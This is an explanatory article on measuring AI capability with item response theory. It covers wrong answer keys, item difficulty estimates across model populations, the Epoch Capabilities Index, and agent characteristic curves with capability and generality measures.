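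Such shared mistakes do seem to happen on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions written by experts. On the six of its 165 questions flagged as suspect, weaker models answered almost at random while stronger ones chose the same plausible wrong option, which produces the same falling curve as a wrong key. Land and Bikel counted all of GPQA's keys as correct because non-experts can't reliably check them, so some of the six keys may in fact be wrong. A falling curve is a good reason to have an expert check a question, but not to change its key automatically.

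Wrong keys can also help identify models that have learned a benchmark's answers. Reward models are trained to score other models' responses, and most of those in the study matched about 38% of the suspect keys on the benchmarks that compare responses. One of them, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, matched 78%. Its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it to do well on them, but its answers alone are not enough to tell which.

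### Using answer probabilities

Takayama and Shimizu combine right-or-wrong results with the probability that a language model assigns to the correct option. A probability, such as 0.8 instead of 1 or 0, shows how close the model came to giving a different answer. They use both kinds of result because probabilities aren't available for every model. Some companies don't release them, and a model that reasons before it answers may have no direct probability to report.

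One set of simulations started with 100 agents that had only right-or-wrong results on 100 items. Adding 50 agents with probabilities reduced the uncertainty about the items slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong results. When the simulations started instead with 100 agents that had probabilities, adding the first agents with right-or-wrong results made the item estimates less precise, because the method gives the noisier results equal weight.

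These simulations assume that the two kinds of result have the same average for a given agent and item. Takayama and Shimizu also fitted their model to real data from 6,544 model entries on MMLU's 14,042 questions. Of these entries, 6,465 had only probabilities, 57 had only right-or-wrong results and 22 had both. For the 22 with both, the right-or-wrong results tended to give higher ability estimates, so the assumption doesn't hold.

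Part of the reason is arithmetic. A model that assigns 60% probability to the correct option on every question always picks the right answer, so its accuracy is 100% even though its average probability is 60%. For these 22 models, combining the two kinds of result gave more precise ability estimates than right-or-wrong results alone, but less precise ones than probabilities alone. The method's main benefit is that it can include models whose probabilities are unavailable.

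Takayama and Shimizu also fitted a separate scale for each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and the questions separated the models much better in some subjects than in others. The average discrimination was 1.93 in high school government and politics but only 0.17 in abstract algebra, where 46 of the 100 questions had a discrimination of zero. Their method doesn't allow negative values, so it can't distinguish a question with a wrong answer key from one that merely fails to separate the models.

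### Few models, and many of them related

All of these item values depend on the population of AI systems tested. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo warn that theirs may change if the set of systems changes, and *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) makes the same point about item response theory in general. Tests for people also have this problem, but it is worse for AI.

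Item difficulties are hard to estimate precisely partly because there are few models to test. Lord had 3,000 people for 90 items, while Land and Bikel had 114 models for about 21,000 questions. Even if we knew every agent's ability exactly, testing 100 agents would give a Rasch item's difficulty a standard error of at least 0.2, so its 95% interval would extend at least about 0.4 units either way. Halving the standard error takes four times as many agents. Asking the same model the same question again can reduce the noise in its answer, but it doesn't increase the number of agents.

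The search for wrong answer keys also becomes less accurate with fewer models. With all 114 models, 98% of the 100 most suspect questions had a wrong key. That figure fell to 90% with 29 models and 71% with seven, below the 75% achieved by a simple count of disagreements.

The number of models also overstates how much independent evidence there is. Developers often make new models by giving an existing one further training, and the new models tend to share its mistakes. If 100 versions of one model all fail a question for the same reason, the fit counts them as 100 separate failures. On questions about high school government and politics, Takayama and Shimizu found that models derived from Mistral, an open model, mostly formed a separate band when they plotted ability against average probability. Land and Bikel selected their models so that no two had results correlated at 0.8 or higher,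 and they still say the effective number of models is below 114.

Adding copies of a single odd agent can even make the ordinary agents look odd. Suppose that ten ordinary agents all solve an arithmetic question, and two of them also solve a proof. An eleventh agent solves the proof but not the arithmetic. The Rasch model compares the two questions using only the agents that solved exactly one of them:

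| Agents tested | Solved only the arithmetic | Solved only the proof | Estimated difference in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten ordinary agents and one odd agent | 8 | 1 | Proof harder by 2.1 units |
| The same agents and 20 copies of the odd one | 8 | 21 | Arithmetic harder by 1.0 unit |

Both rows have the same questions and ordinary agents. But in the second row, eight of the ten ordinary agents fail the "easy" proof and solve the supposedly harder question paired with it. On a longer test with the same pattern, a person-fit statistic would flag those eight as the unusual ones. Adding 20 copies of a test-taker is easy with an AI system but impossible with a pupil.

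In Rasch's model, comparisons of difficulty don't depend on which agents are tested, but this holds only when the agents fit the model, and the odd agent doesn't. An evaluator could remove the agents that don't fit, but which agents fit depends on which kind is in the majority. The mix of agents therefore affects the difficulty scale much as the mix of domains affects an average score.

### Fixing difficulties in advance

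One solution is to estimate the difficulties on one group of agents and keep them fixed when testing new ones. A new agent's results then can't affect the difficulties, however many copies of it are tested. Fluid Benchmarking works this way. Hofmann and colleagues estimated the item values from 102 models, excluding the six test models and their close relatives.

The choice of the original group still matters. If it included the 21 odd agents, the arithmetic question would count as harder than the proof for every agent tested afterwards. Fixing the difficulties makes later agents' scores comparable with one another, but it doesn't show that the original group was well chosen.

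It also assumes that the items have the same relative difficulties for the new agent as they had for the group. Psychometricians call a failure of this assumption differential item functioning, which means that an item is harder for one kind of test-taker than for another of the same ability. For example, a model with a calculator may find long multiplication much easier than its other results would suggest, and a model that saw some of the questions in training will find those easier too.

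The results of Hofmann and colleagues support the assumption for language models similar to the original 102, since the item values worked well for six models outside that group. They are weaker evidence about a system that works differently, such as one that reasons at length before answering. Land and Bikel tested their fit by hiding 10% of the results and predicting them from the rest. The average error (log-loss) was 0.271, compared with 0.339 for predictions from each question's success rate alone. But the hidden results came from models whose other answers were used in the fit, so this doesn't test how well the item values apply to a new model.

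The test also has to be given and scored the same way. Takayama and Shimizu compared results from two sources for 22 overlapping models. They held the item values fixed, but the same model's ability still differed between the sources because they used different prompts and scored the answers differently.

Fixed difficulties also become less useful as models improve. If none of the original models solved a question, the data can't show how hard it is, so all such questions get roughly the same maximum difficulty. An adaptive test of a stronger model soon reaches these questions and can't rank them by difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the item values regularly with results from new models.

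Updating a benchmark requires results for individual questions, which many evaluators don't publish. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) provides a common format and a shared database for these results. In a small case study, it found that questions in GPQA Diamond varied less in difficulty than games in Wordle Arena, a word-guessing benchmark. When questions are close in difficulty, a modest rise in ability can take a model from failing most of them to solving most of them, so a benchmark like GPQA may need new questions sooner.

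Each update also makes the difficulties depend on a new set of models, which keeping them fixed was meant to avoid. Evaluators can link the old and new scales through questions that appear in both, but only if the relative difficulties of those questions have stayed the same. If newer models do better on some of these questions for reasons unrelated to general ability, such as having seen the answers, the link will make those models look more capable than they are.

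## How does one index combine benchmarks of different difficulty?

Total benchmark scores are easier to find than results for individual questions, because AI companies and independent testers report them for dozens of benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, uses these totals to build the Epoch Capabilities Index. It treats each benchmark as one large item with its own difficulty, and gives each model one capability number on the same scale.

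A single benchmark can compare models only within a narrow range of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, note that OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, although the second was much more capable. Similarly, OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning. The paper's method combines easy and hard benchmarks into one scale that can separate both pairs. Google DeepMind funded the work and employs two of the paper's authors, but Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as Epoch's own independent product.

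### The equation and the fit

The formula is the two-parameter model from item response theory, with a benchmark score between 0% and 100% in place of a pass or a fail:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI compares C to a chess player's rating and D to a chess puzzle's rating.

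The slope corresponds to an item's discrimination. It is steep if a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, and shallow if they range from easy to very hard.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. A mild penalty on large values keeps the estimates from becoming extreme. The program does not use models' release dates or the amount of computing power used to train them.

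Epoch has since switched the index to a Bayesian fit, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The fit starts with a wide range of possible values and uses the scores to narrow it. This gives a range of plausible capabilities for each model, and Epoch publishes the average of that range. The new fit also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, where scores are most sensitive to capability.

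### Comparing two models through a third

Suppose that model G took only an easy benchmark, model H took only a hard one, and model L took both.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| G | 50% | not tested |
| L | 88% | 27% |
| H | not tested | 73% |

If both slopes are 1 and the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, the comparison takes four steps:

1. G scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 0.
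2. L scores 88% on the same benchmark, so its capability is 2.
3. L scores only 27% on the hard benchmark, which must therefore be one unit above L, at 3.
4. H scores 73% on the hard benchmark, so its capability is one unit above that, at 4.

H is four units more capable than G, although they have no benchmark in common. This comparison depends entirely on L. If L happened to be weak in the hard benchmark's subject and scored 12% on it, the benchmark's difficulty would be 4 and H's capability would be 5, even though H's own results had not changed.

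The estimates also depend on the benchmarks' slopes. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 2, the original scores would put H at 3 instead of 4. Estimating that slope requires scores from several models at different levels on the same benchmark, so one linking model isn't enough. The real index uses many overlapping models, which also reduces the effect of any one model's quirks.

### Anchoring the scale

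As with single questions, the scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit, so researchers must choose them. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

On the paper's scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which is 66% higher. On the public index in September 2026, GPT-4 scored 126.2 and GPT-5 scored 150, which is only 19% higher. Neither percentage is meaningful, because each depends on the choice of zero. Comparing differences between scores makes more sense. OpenAI's o1-mini is 53% of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the paper's scale and 44% of the way on the public index. These two figures would be identical if only the zero and the unit had changed, but the data and the fitting method changed too.

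A difference in capability also predicts a difference in scores, which depends on the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that share a difficulty of 145.4: ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) and WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks). A model that rises from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has the steeper slope, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* states that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But as with Rasch's scale, that spacing comes from the choice of curve. On the logistic curve, going from 80% to 90% on a benchmark takes twice the gain in capability that going from 50% to 60% does. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, on which both steps take the same gain. The straight line fitted slightly better, explaining 86.8% of the variation in scores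 compared with 86.4%, so the scores don't favour either spacing by much.

The choice of spacing may be one reason the index can clash with people's impressions. When Ho and colleagues included older data, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.0, yet many people found the second step less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change feel gradual, and they warn that the estimates for early models are based on little data.

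### Scores and trend

The table gives some of the values Epoch AI published in early September 2026. Each interval has a 90% chance of containing the model's capability, if the assumptions of the fit are right.

| Model | Released | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | anchor |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
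| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | anchor |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

Claude Fable 5 had the highest value in that edition, but GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were all within 1.5 points of it. Their intervals are about six points wide, so their order is far from certain. The anchors have no interval because their values are fixed by definition, and uncertainty tends to grow with distance from them. StableLM-Tuned-Alpha 7B, a small model from 2023, has an interval from 33 to 72.

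Epoch AI estimates that frontier scores have risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For models without such reasoning, the pace was 6 points a year. That figure covers March 2023 to February 2025, so the comparison is largely between an earlier period and a later one, and reasoning was not the only thing that changed.

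Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that progress became 90% faster in April 2024, a few months before the first reasoning models. Ho and colleagues found a similar break with a similar method, but when they ran their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the method to prompt further investigation.

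### Why a model's score changes

A model's value can change long after its release. Epoch AI explains that the fit covers all the data at once, so new results for other models can shift a model's value even if its own results haven't changed. In the example above, a new score for L would move H.

| Model | Earlier value | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | between 152 and 153 | 155.1 |
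| GPT-5.5 Pro | 159 in April 2026, 160 in June | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 161 in June 2026 | 162.5 |

The earlier value for Gemini 3 Pro comes from Epoch AI, and the value for GPT-5.2 Pro comes from Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models. Tech Jacks Solutions reported the April value for GPT-5.5 Pro, and ProPakistani reported the two June values.

These changes are small compared with the 36 points between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, but they matter when comparing models with similar scores. GPT-5.5 Pro gained nearly three points, equal to about ten weeks of progress at the current pace. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than GPT-5.2 Pro in the earlier figures and now scores lower, though the two earlier figures may come from different editions.

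Changes in method can also shift scores between editions, even without new results. AIgazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method* reports that Epoch switched from scoring a model's settings separately, such as different reasoning modes, to using its best result across all of them. This gives models tested in many settings more chances of a high score by luck. Because the scores of GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are fixed as anchors, a revised estimate of either model's ability also changes the other models' scores. Comparisons between two models should therefore use scores from the same edition.

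### What decides who counts as more capable

Because the index gives each model a single number, the choice of benchmarks determines which skills raise that number. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy for the best models, and adds older ones to extend the scale downward. Every benchmark must produce scores between 0 and 1, which excludes ratings based on head-to-head votes. The index now covers 41 benchmarks.

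Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their selection of benchmarks probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning. It includes four mathematics benchmarks (FrontierMath, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME and GSM8K) and at least three on programming (SWE-bench Verified, Aider polyglot and GSO-Bench). Epoch ran five of the listed benchmarks itself, three of which test mathematics. It gave these tests to many of the same models, so mathematics probably influences the fit more than its share of the list suggests.

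The slopes also weight the benchmarks. Assuming equal noise, the formula for item information implies that an ARC-AGI score gives about seven times as much information as a WeirdML score about a model at their shared difficulty. WeirdML is more informative only for models more than about 18 points from that difficulty. Nobody at Epoch chooses these weights, but they depend on which benchmarks are included. A benchmark gets a steep slope when its scores rise in step with capability as measured by the other benchmarks. A group of similar benchmarks can therefore pull the scale toward the skill they share, while a benchmark of an unrelated skill gets a shallow slope and has little weight.

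The index also gives a benchmark no extra weight just for being difficult. Epoch AI states that performance on harder benchmarks is more informative about general capability, but that is true only for strong models.

Splitting a benchmark also changes the result. Ho and colleagues point out that arbitrarily dividing a benchmark into two of similar difficulty doubles its weight in the fit, even though the underlying answers are the same. Suppose model J scores 73% in mathematics and 50% in coding, model K scores the reverse, and the two benchmarks have the same slope and difficulty. J and K tie. If we split the coding benchmark in half and keep the slopes and difficulties fixed, K leads by about a third of a unit. So the index has the same weakness as a sum over domains. Ho and colleagues propose collecting results for individual questions and fitting those instead.

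Real models differ in this way. Anthropic's Claude models tend to do better than the index predicts on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models show the opposite pattern. A scale with more coding benchmarks would favour Claude, and one with more image tasks would favour Gemini. Ho and colleagues regard the single number as a deliberate simplification that still predicts most scores well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the number explains 81% of the variation on average.

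Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model needs at least two results in a domain to get a score there. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well in mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general score of 160. These indexes show a model's specialities but don't change the mix of benchmarks behind the general index. Other evaluators can choose a different mix, and an online profile titled *Epoch AI* describes an internal version of the index at Anthropic that uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Few results connect the private benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

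### Dropping benchmarks

Ho and colleagues tested how much the choice of benchmarks matters by dropping some at random and refitting the model to the rest, 100 times. With all the benchmarks, the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, or about 13 points on the public index. Across the random selections, the median was 0.54, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. Using a different benchmark as the anchor also made little difference.

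This is good evidence that the upward trend doesn't depend on a few benchmarks. It is weaker evidence that the trend doesn't depend on the mix of domains, because a random selection from a list that leans toward mathematics will usually lean the same way. Removing all the mathematics benchmarks would test this more directly. Neighbouring models could also change places without changing the trend, and most readers of a ranking look at the order of neighbouring models.

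Another limitation is that smaller models have less complete results. Epoch AI acknowledged this in replies to readers of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, explaining that it prioritizes testing the most advanced models.

Companies may also publish only their best scores, or tune their models to well-known benchmarks. To address selective publication, Epoch AI includes results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards, which report poor scores as well as good ones. It acknowledges that the index may overestimate some models because of such tuning.

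Ho and colleagues looked for signs of such tuning by comparing nine benchmarks on which a leading company had published a score with ten on which none had. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, or two to three months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps of similar size, so the difference wasn't statistically significant. But 19 benchmarks are too few to rule out a modest effect, and an average over all models could hide heavy tuning by a few developers. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune more aggressively than others. If so, the index understates how far those models are behind proprietary ones.

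## How is ability read from an agent characteristic curve?

The scales described so far all need many test-takers, because they estimate the difficulty of a question or benchmark from the results of the systems that attempted it. If the difficulty of each item is already known, one agent's results are enough. The evaluator plots the agent's success rate against difficulty and reads its ability from the resulting agent characteristic curve.

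### From person curves to agent curves

*The Person Response Curve* (Trabin and Weiss, 1979) traces the idea to two papers that Mosier published in 1940 and 1942. Mosier borrowed it from psychophysics, the study of how people perceive stimuli of different strengths, and treated an item's difficulty like the strength of a stimulus. He defined a person's ability as the difficulty at which they got half the items right, and measured their variability by the width of the curve around that point. When he compared odd-numbered items with even-numbered ones, the reliability was 0.88 for ability but only 0.55 for variability, where 1 is perfect agreement. Trabin and Weiss suspect that the low reliability for variability is why nobody pursued the subject for 30 years.

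Weiss arrived at the same curve in 1973 while working on adaptive tests, and called it a trace line. Vale and Weiss renamed it the "subject characteristic curve" in 1975 and checked whether people produce the same curve twice. Between 47% and 67% of the variation in the curves was common to the two sittings. Lumsden, working independently, called it the "person characteristic curve" in 1977, and Trabin and Weiss called it the "person response curve" in a 1983 chapter. The current name, "agent characteristic curve", comes from AI research, where Hernández-Orallo used it in his 2017 book *The Measure of All Minds*.

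Lumsden also proposed an explanation for why the curve slopes. A person's ability fluctuates from moment to moment while each item's difficulty stays fixed, and the person solves an item whenever their ability is above its difficulty. The height of the curve at a given difficulty is then the share of moments at which the person's ability exceeds that difficulty. The more a person's ability fluctuates, the gentler the slope, and if it were perfectly steady, the curve would drop vertically. Item response theory usually assumes instead that ability is constant and each response is partly random. But Lumsden's explanation makes the measures below much easier to understand, whether or not it is true of people or machines.

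### Drawing the curve for one agent

Trabin and Weiss draw the curve in three steps:

1. Give one person items with a wide range of difficulties.
2. Group the items by difficulty, and work out the share that the person got right in each group.
3. Plot these shares against difficulty and join the points.

Ability can be read from the curve without assuming a formula for its shape. Trabin and Weiss tried this with 151 students, who each answered 216 vocabulary questions in nine groups of 24. Average success fell from 87% in the easiest group to 33% in the two hardest. Guessing among the five options would have given 20%.

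Each point on a person's curve is based on only 24 answers, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and small bumps in the curve can be sampling error. Trabin and Weiss therefore compared each curve with the one that the three-parameter model predicts for a person of that ability. Fifteen students departed significantly from the prediction, compared with about eight expected by chance. Only four did so on both the whole test and each half. One of these four got 75% right in the easiest group and 50% in the third hardest. This student may have been careless on the easy questions and guessed luckily on the harder ones, or may have been a foreign student with a specialized knowledge of English.

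The difficulties in this study came from earlier students in the same psychology course, so the height of a student's curve depended only on that student, but the items' positions along the horizontal axis depended on those earlier students. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) removes this dependence where possible by using intrinsic difficulty, such as the number of smells a rat has to remember. With intrinsic difficulty, adding 20 copies of an odd agent, which reversed the difficulties in the Rasch example, doesn't change any other agent's curve.

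If the items on a scale are in the wrong order of difficulty for some agents, a dip in an agent's curve may be due more to the scale than to the agent. *The Person Response Function as a Tool in Person-Fit Research* (Sijtsma and Meijer, 2001) defines the curve only within models where the items have the same order of difficulty for everyone.

### Capability, spread and generality

If the curve is a smooth S-shape, we can describe it by where it falls and how steeply. *Person Fit and Person Reliability* explains that Lumsden's approach treats the slope as the person's reliability, just as the slope of an item's curve is its discrimination. But the curve of a single agent on a few dozen items is often too jagged to have a meaningful slope. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues therefore define measures that work on a curve of any shape. If ψ(h) is the agent's success rate on items of difficulty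 h, then:

- Capability: Ψ = ∫ψ(h) dh, the area under the curve
- First moment: M = ∫h·ψ(h) dh, which weights each success by its difficulty
- Expected difficulty: H = M / Ψ, the average difficulty of the successes
- Spread: S = √(2M − Ψ²)
- Generality: Γ = 1 / S

Capability, expected difficulty and spread all have the same units as difficulty. The formula for spread is based on an agent that solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it. The average difficulty of its successes is half its capability, so 2M equals Ψ² and the spread is zero. If an agent with the same capability fails some easier tasks and solves harder ones instead, the average difficulty of its successes is higher and its spread is positive.

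Three agents with the same capability can have very different spreads:

| Success rate | Capability | First moment | Expected difficulty | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% up to difficulty 5, then 0% | 5 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 0 | infinite |
| 50% from 0 to 10, then 0% | 5 | 25 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 0% up to 5, 100% from 5 to 10, then 0% | 5 | 37.5 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

In Lumsden's terms, capability is the average of the agent's fluctuating ability and spread is its standard deviation. The agent that succeeds half the time up to difficulty 10 behaves as if its ability were 10 half the time and 0 the rest, so its average is 5 and its standard deviation is 5. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove that spread equals the standard deviation when the curve has the shape of a normal distribution, and the equality also holds for any curve that never rises. The agent that solves only the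 hard items has a rising curve, so Lumsden's account doesn't apply to it.

Agents C and D, who tied at 67% on the five-level test, also tie on capability. If each level is one unit wide, both have an area of 3.35, but C's spread is 1.0 and D's is 2.2. Doubling the number of easy questions raised C's average above D's but left both agents' capabilities unchanged, because capability weights each level by its width on the scale, not by its number of questions.

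"Generality" has a narrower meaning here than usual, since an agent can be perfectly general at multiplication and useless at everything else. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo give the example of a pocket calculator, which we regard as a general tool for multiplication even though it fails on numbers too long for its display. A calculator that could multiply only even numbers would not be general, however many digits it could handle. Whether one curve can sensibly mix several domains is a separate problem.

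Guessing can also distort the area under the curve. An agent that knows nothing but guesses correctly 25% of the time at every difficulty has a capability of 2.5 on a scale that ends at 10, and 5 on a scale that ends at 20. An earlier report, Hernández-Orallo's *I.G* (2018), suggests setting a threshold for what counts as success or setting a maximum difficulty. A maximum makes the area finite, but the guesser's score still depends on where the scale ends.

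To compare tests with different scales, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use normalised generality, which compares an agent's spread with that of a flat curve of equal area over the same range. It is 1 for a single drop from full success to full failure, 0 for a flat curve, and −1 for an agent that fails everything easy and solves everything hard. Between 0 and 1, it equals √(1 − S²/F²), where S is the agent's spread and F is the flat curve's. The square root makes small departures from flatness look large. Agent D has a normalised generality of 0.30, compared with 0.90 for agent C, even though D's success rate only falls from 70% to 60%. A value around 0.3 therefore means that difficulty made very little difference.

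### The 2021 experiments

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied these measures to people, animals and machines. In one experiment, they gave 496 people 23 of Elithorn's mazes, in which the solver must find a route that collects as many yellow dots as possible. Difficulty depends on features such as maze size and the number of steps, and ranged from 8.88 to 19.41 in these mazes.

The average normalised generality was 0.31. Sixty-six people, about 13%, had a value below zero, meaning they failed more on the easier mazes. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that these people may have used strategies that suit only some mazes, such as staying near the middle. Chance could also explain the negative values, because with only 23 mazes each, a person whose true curve falls gently will sometimes end up below zero. The figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

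Even so, some individuals were very general, which a conventional analysis of the group would miss. In a factor analysis, which looks for common causes behind correlated results, no single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variation.

In the letter series test, the task is to find a missing letter in a sequence. The difficulty of each of its 35 problems is calculated from the shortest and fastest program that produces the series, so it doesn't depend on any test-taker's results. The 48 people who took the test had an average normalised generality of 0.45, which suggests that this measure of difficulty captures at least part of what people find hard.

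The 12 artificial systems were mostly less general than the people. Several answered every problem with the same letter and scored close to zero. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions, *repdiff* and *alternate*, had high capabilities, between 11 and 12, but were less general than most of the people. They could solve difficult series that followed such a progression but failed on simple ones that followed another pattern. MagicHaskeller, which writes small programs from examples and was not designed for letter series, was about average for a person in both capability and generality.

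| Test | Test-takers | Mean normalised generality | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elithorn's mazes | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people and 12 artificial systems | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Recognising distorted images | People, macaques and six neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering smells | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Classifying irises, difficulty from similar flowers | 419 programs | 0.75 | −0.32 |
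| Classifying irises, difficulty from a decision tree | 419 programs | 0.84 | 0.11 |

The rat results show what spread can add. Researchers usually score this test by counting how many correct answers a rat gives in a row before its first mistake, which makes sense only if a rat remembers perfectly up to some number of smells and then fails. But the curves were nearly flat from a handful of smells to about 70, so a rat's success depended little on how many smells it had to remember, and a single "memory capacity" describes its performance badly.

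On the image test, people were the most capable and the most general, and the neural network GoogLeNet v3 came second on both measures. People and macaques, but none of the networks, were right more than 60% of the time on all the easiest images. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that the correlation of 0.92 may be an effect of the experiment, which covered only a small range of difficulties.

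These findings about machines date from 2021 or earlier. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues concluded that people tended to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time, and described large language models as reasonably good at a wide range of very simple tasks. Their comparison involved image classifiers and hand-written programs for letter series, so we can't infer from it how general later language models are.

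There was an exception even among the tested systems: on a benchmark of 140 short learning tasks, people and simple reinforcement learning programs had similar capabilities, and the programs were more general. But each group's curve pooled the results of all its members. If ten people each succeed at every task up to a certain difficulty and fail at every harder one, but that difficulty is different for each person, their pooled curve slopes gently. Pooling therefore makes a varied group look less general than its members, and it affects people more than it affects near-identical programs.

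Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also used the measures to re-examine Spearman's law of diminishing returns, a disputed claim that success on one mental test predicts success on others less well among abler people. In their version, more capable agents should be less general. The only substantial negative correlation between capability and generality was for the 419 programs that sorted irises into three species, and it depended on how difficulty was defined. When difficulty was the share of the ten most similar flowers that belonged to a different species, the correlation was −0.32. When it was the number of steps a decision tree took to classify the flower, the correlation was 0.11, and the most capable program changed from a neural network to a linear discriminant. The programs and flowers were the same in both cases, so an agent's score based on intrinsic difficulty still depends on the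 evaluator's choice of difficulty measure, even though it doesn't depend on other agents.

Video games, chess tournaments and some tests of apes had no intrinsic measure of difficulty, so Hernández-Orallo and colleagues derived difficulty from the results. Average generality was between 0.73 and 0.91, except in one chess tournament whose published value conflicts with their own description. Much of this generality results from the method, because in several cases they converted each score into passes and fails at a series of marks and counted higher marks as harder items. An agent that passes a high mark must also pass the lower marks for the same task, which pushes its curve toward a single drop.

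### Rescaling difficulty changes the area

Capability has a weakness that more data cannot fix. Suppose a task's difficulty is the number of minutes it takes a person. Agent V succeeds at half the tasks of up to 16 minutes and at none that take longer. Agent W succeeds at all tasks of up to 6 minutes and at none that take longer. Now replace minutes with log₂(1 + minutes), which keeps the tasks in the same order and leaves zero at zero.

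| Agent | Success rate | Area in minutes | Area on the logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 50% up to 16 minutes | 8 | 2.04 |
| W | 100% up to 6 minutes | 6 | 2.81 |

V is more capable when difficulty is measured in minutes, and W is more capable when it is measured on the logarithmic scale, although each agent's results are the same in both cases. Tasks between 6 and 16 minutes, which V can sometimes do and W can't do at all, take up 62% of the range up to 16 minutes, but only 31% on the logarithmic scale.

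Hernández-Orallo acknowledges in the 2018 report that the area under the curve changes even when a rescaling keeps the order of difficulties. He describes capability as a weighted sum that gives equal weight to every stretch of the difficulty scale, and he prefers scales whose units can be added. That narrows the choice but doesn't settle it, because both minutes and doublings can be added. A logarithmic scale is natural if going from a 16-minute task to a 32-minute task should count as the same step as going from 1 minute to 2, whereas minutes are natural if what matters is the amount of human labour saved.

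The ranking of two agents depends on the difficulty scale only when their curves cross. If one agent's success rate is at least as high as the other's at every difficulty, and higher over some stretch, the area under its curve is larger on any scale. If each agent is better over some stretch, we can reverse the ranking by widening one stretch or narrowing the other. This is the same partial ordering that we get from comparing agents domain by domain, with stretches of difficulty in place of domains and the choice of unit in place of the choice of weights.

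### What a 50% point keeps and what it ignores

Rescaling difficulty doesn't reverse the order of two agents' 50% points, provided that their curves decrease. Suppose one agent's curve crosses 50% at 10 minutes and another's at 6. On the logarithmic scale the crossings are at 3.46 and 2.81, so the first agent is still ahead. Rescaling moves the items along the axis without changing their order or each agent's success rate on them, so items easier than an agent's 50% point stay easier. In Lumsden's terms, the 50% point is the median of the agent's fluctuating ability and capability is the mean. If a rescaling keeps the order of difficulties, the new median is the old median rescaled, but which of two agents has the higher mean can change. The distance between two 50% points still depends on the scale, as with the Rasch model.

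If the curve isn't decreasing, there may be no single 50% point. The curve of *repdiff* on the letter series has a sawtooth shape, and such a curve can cross 50% several times. Capability is still well defined for such an agent, which is one reason for using an area. Agent V has a different problem. It succeeds exactly half the time at every difficulty up to 16 minutes, so any point in that range could count as its 50% point. If it succeeded 51% of the time, its 50% point would be 16 minutes, well above W's 6, and at 49% it would have none. Its capability would be 8.2 minutes in the first case and 7.8 in the second.

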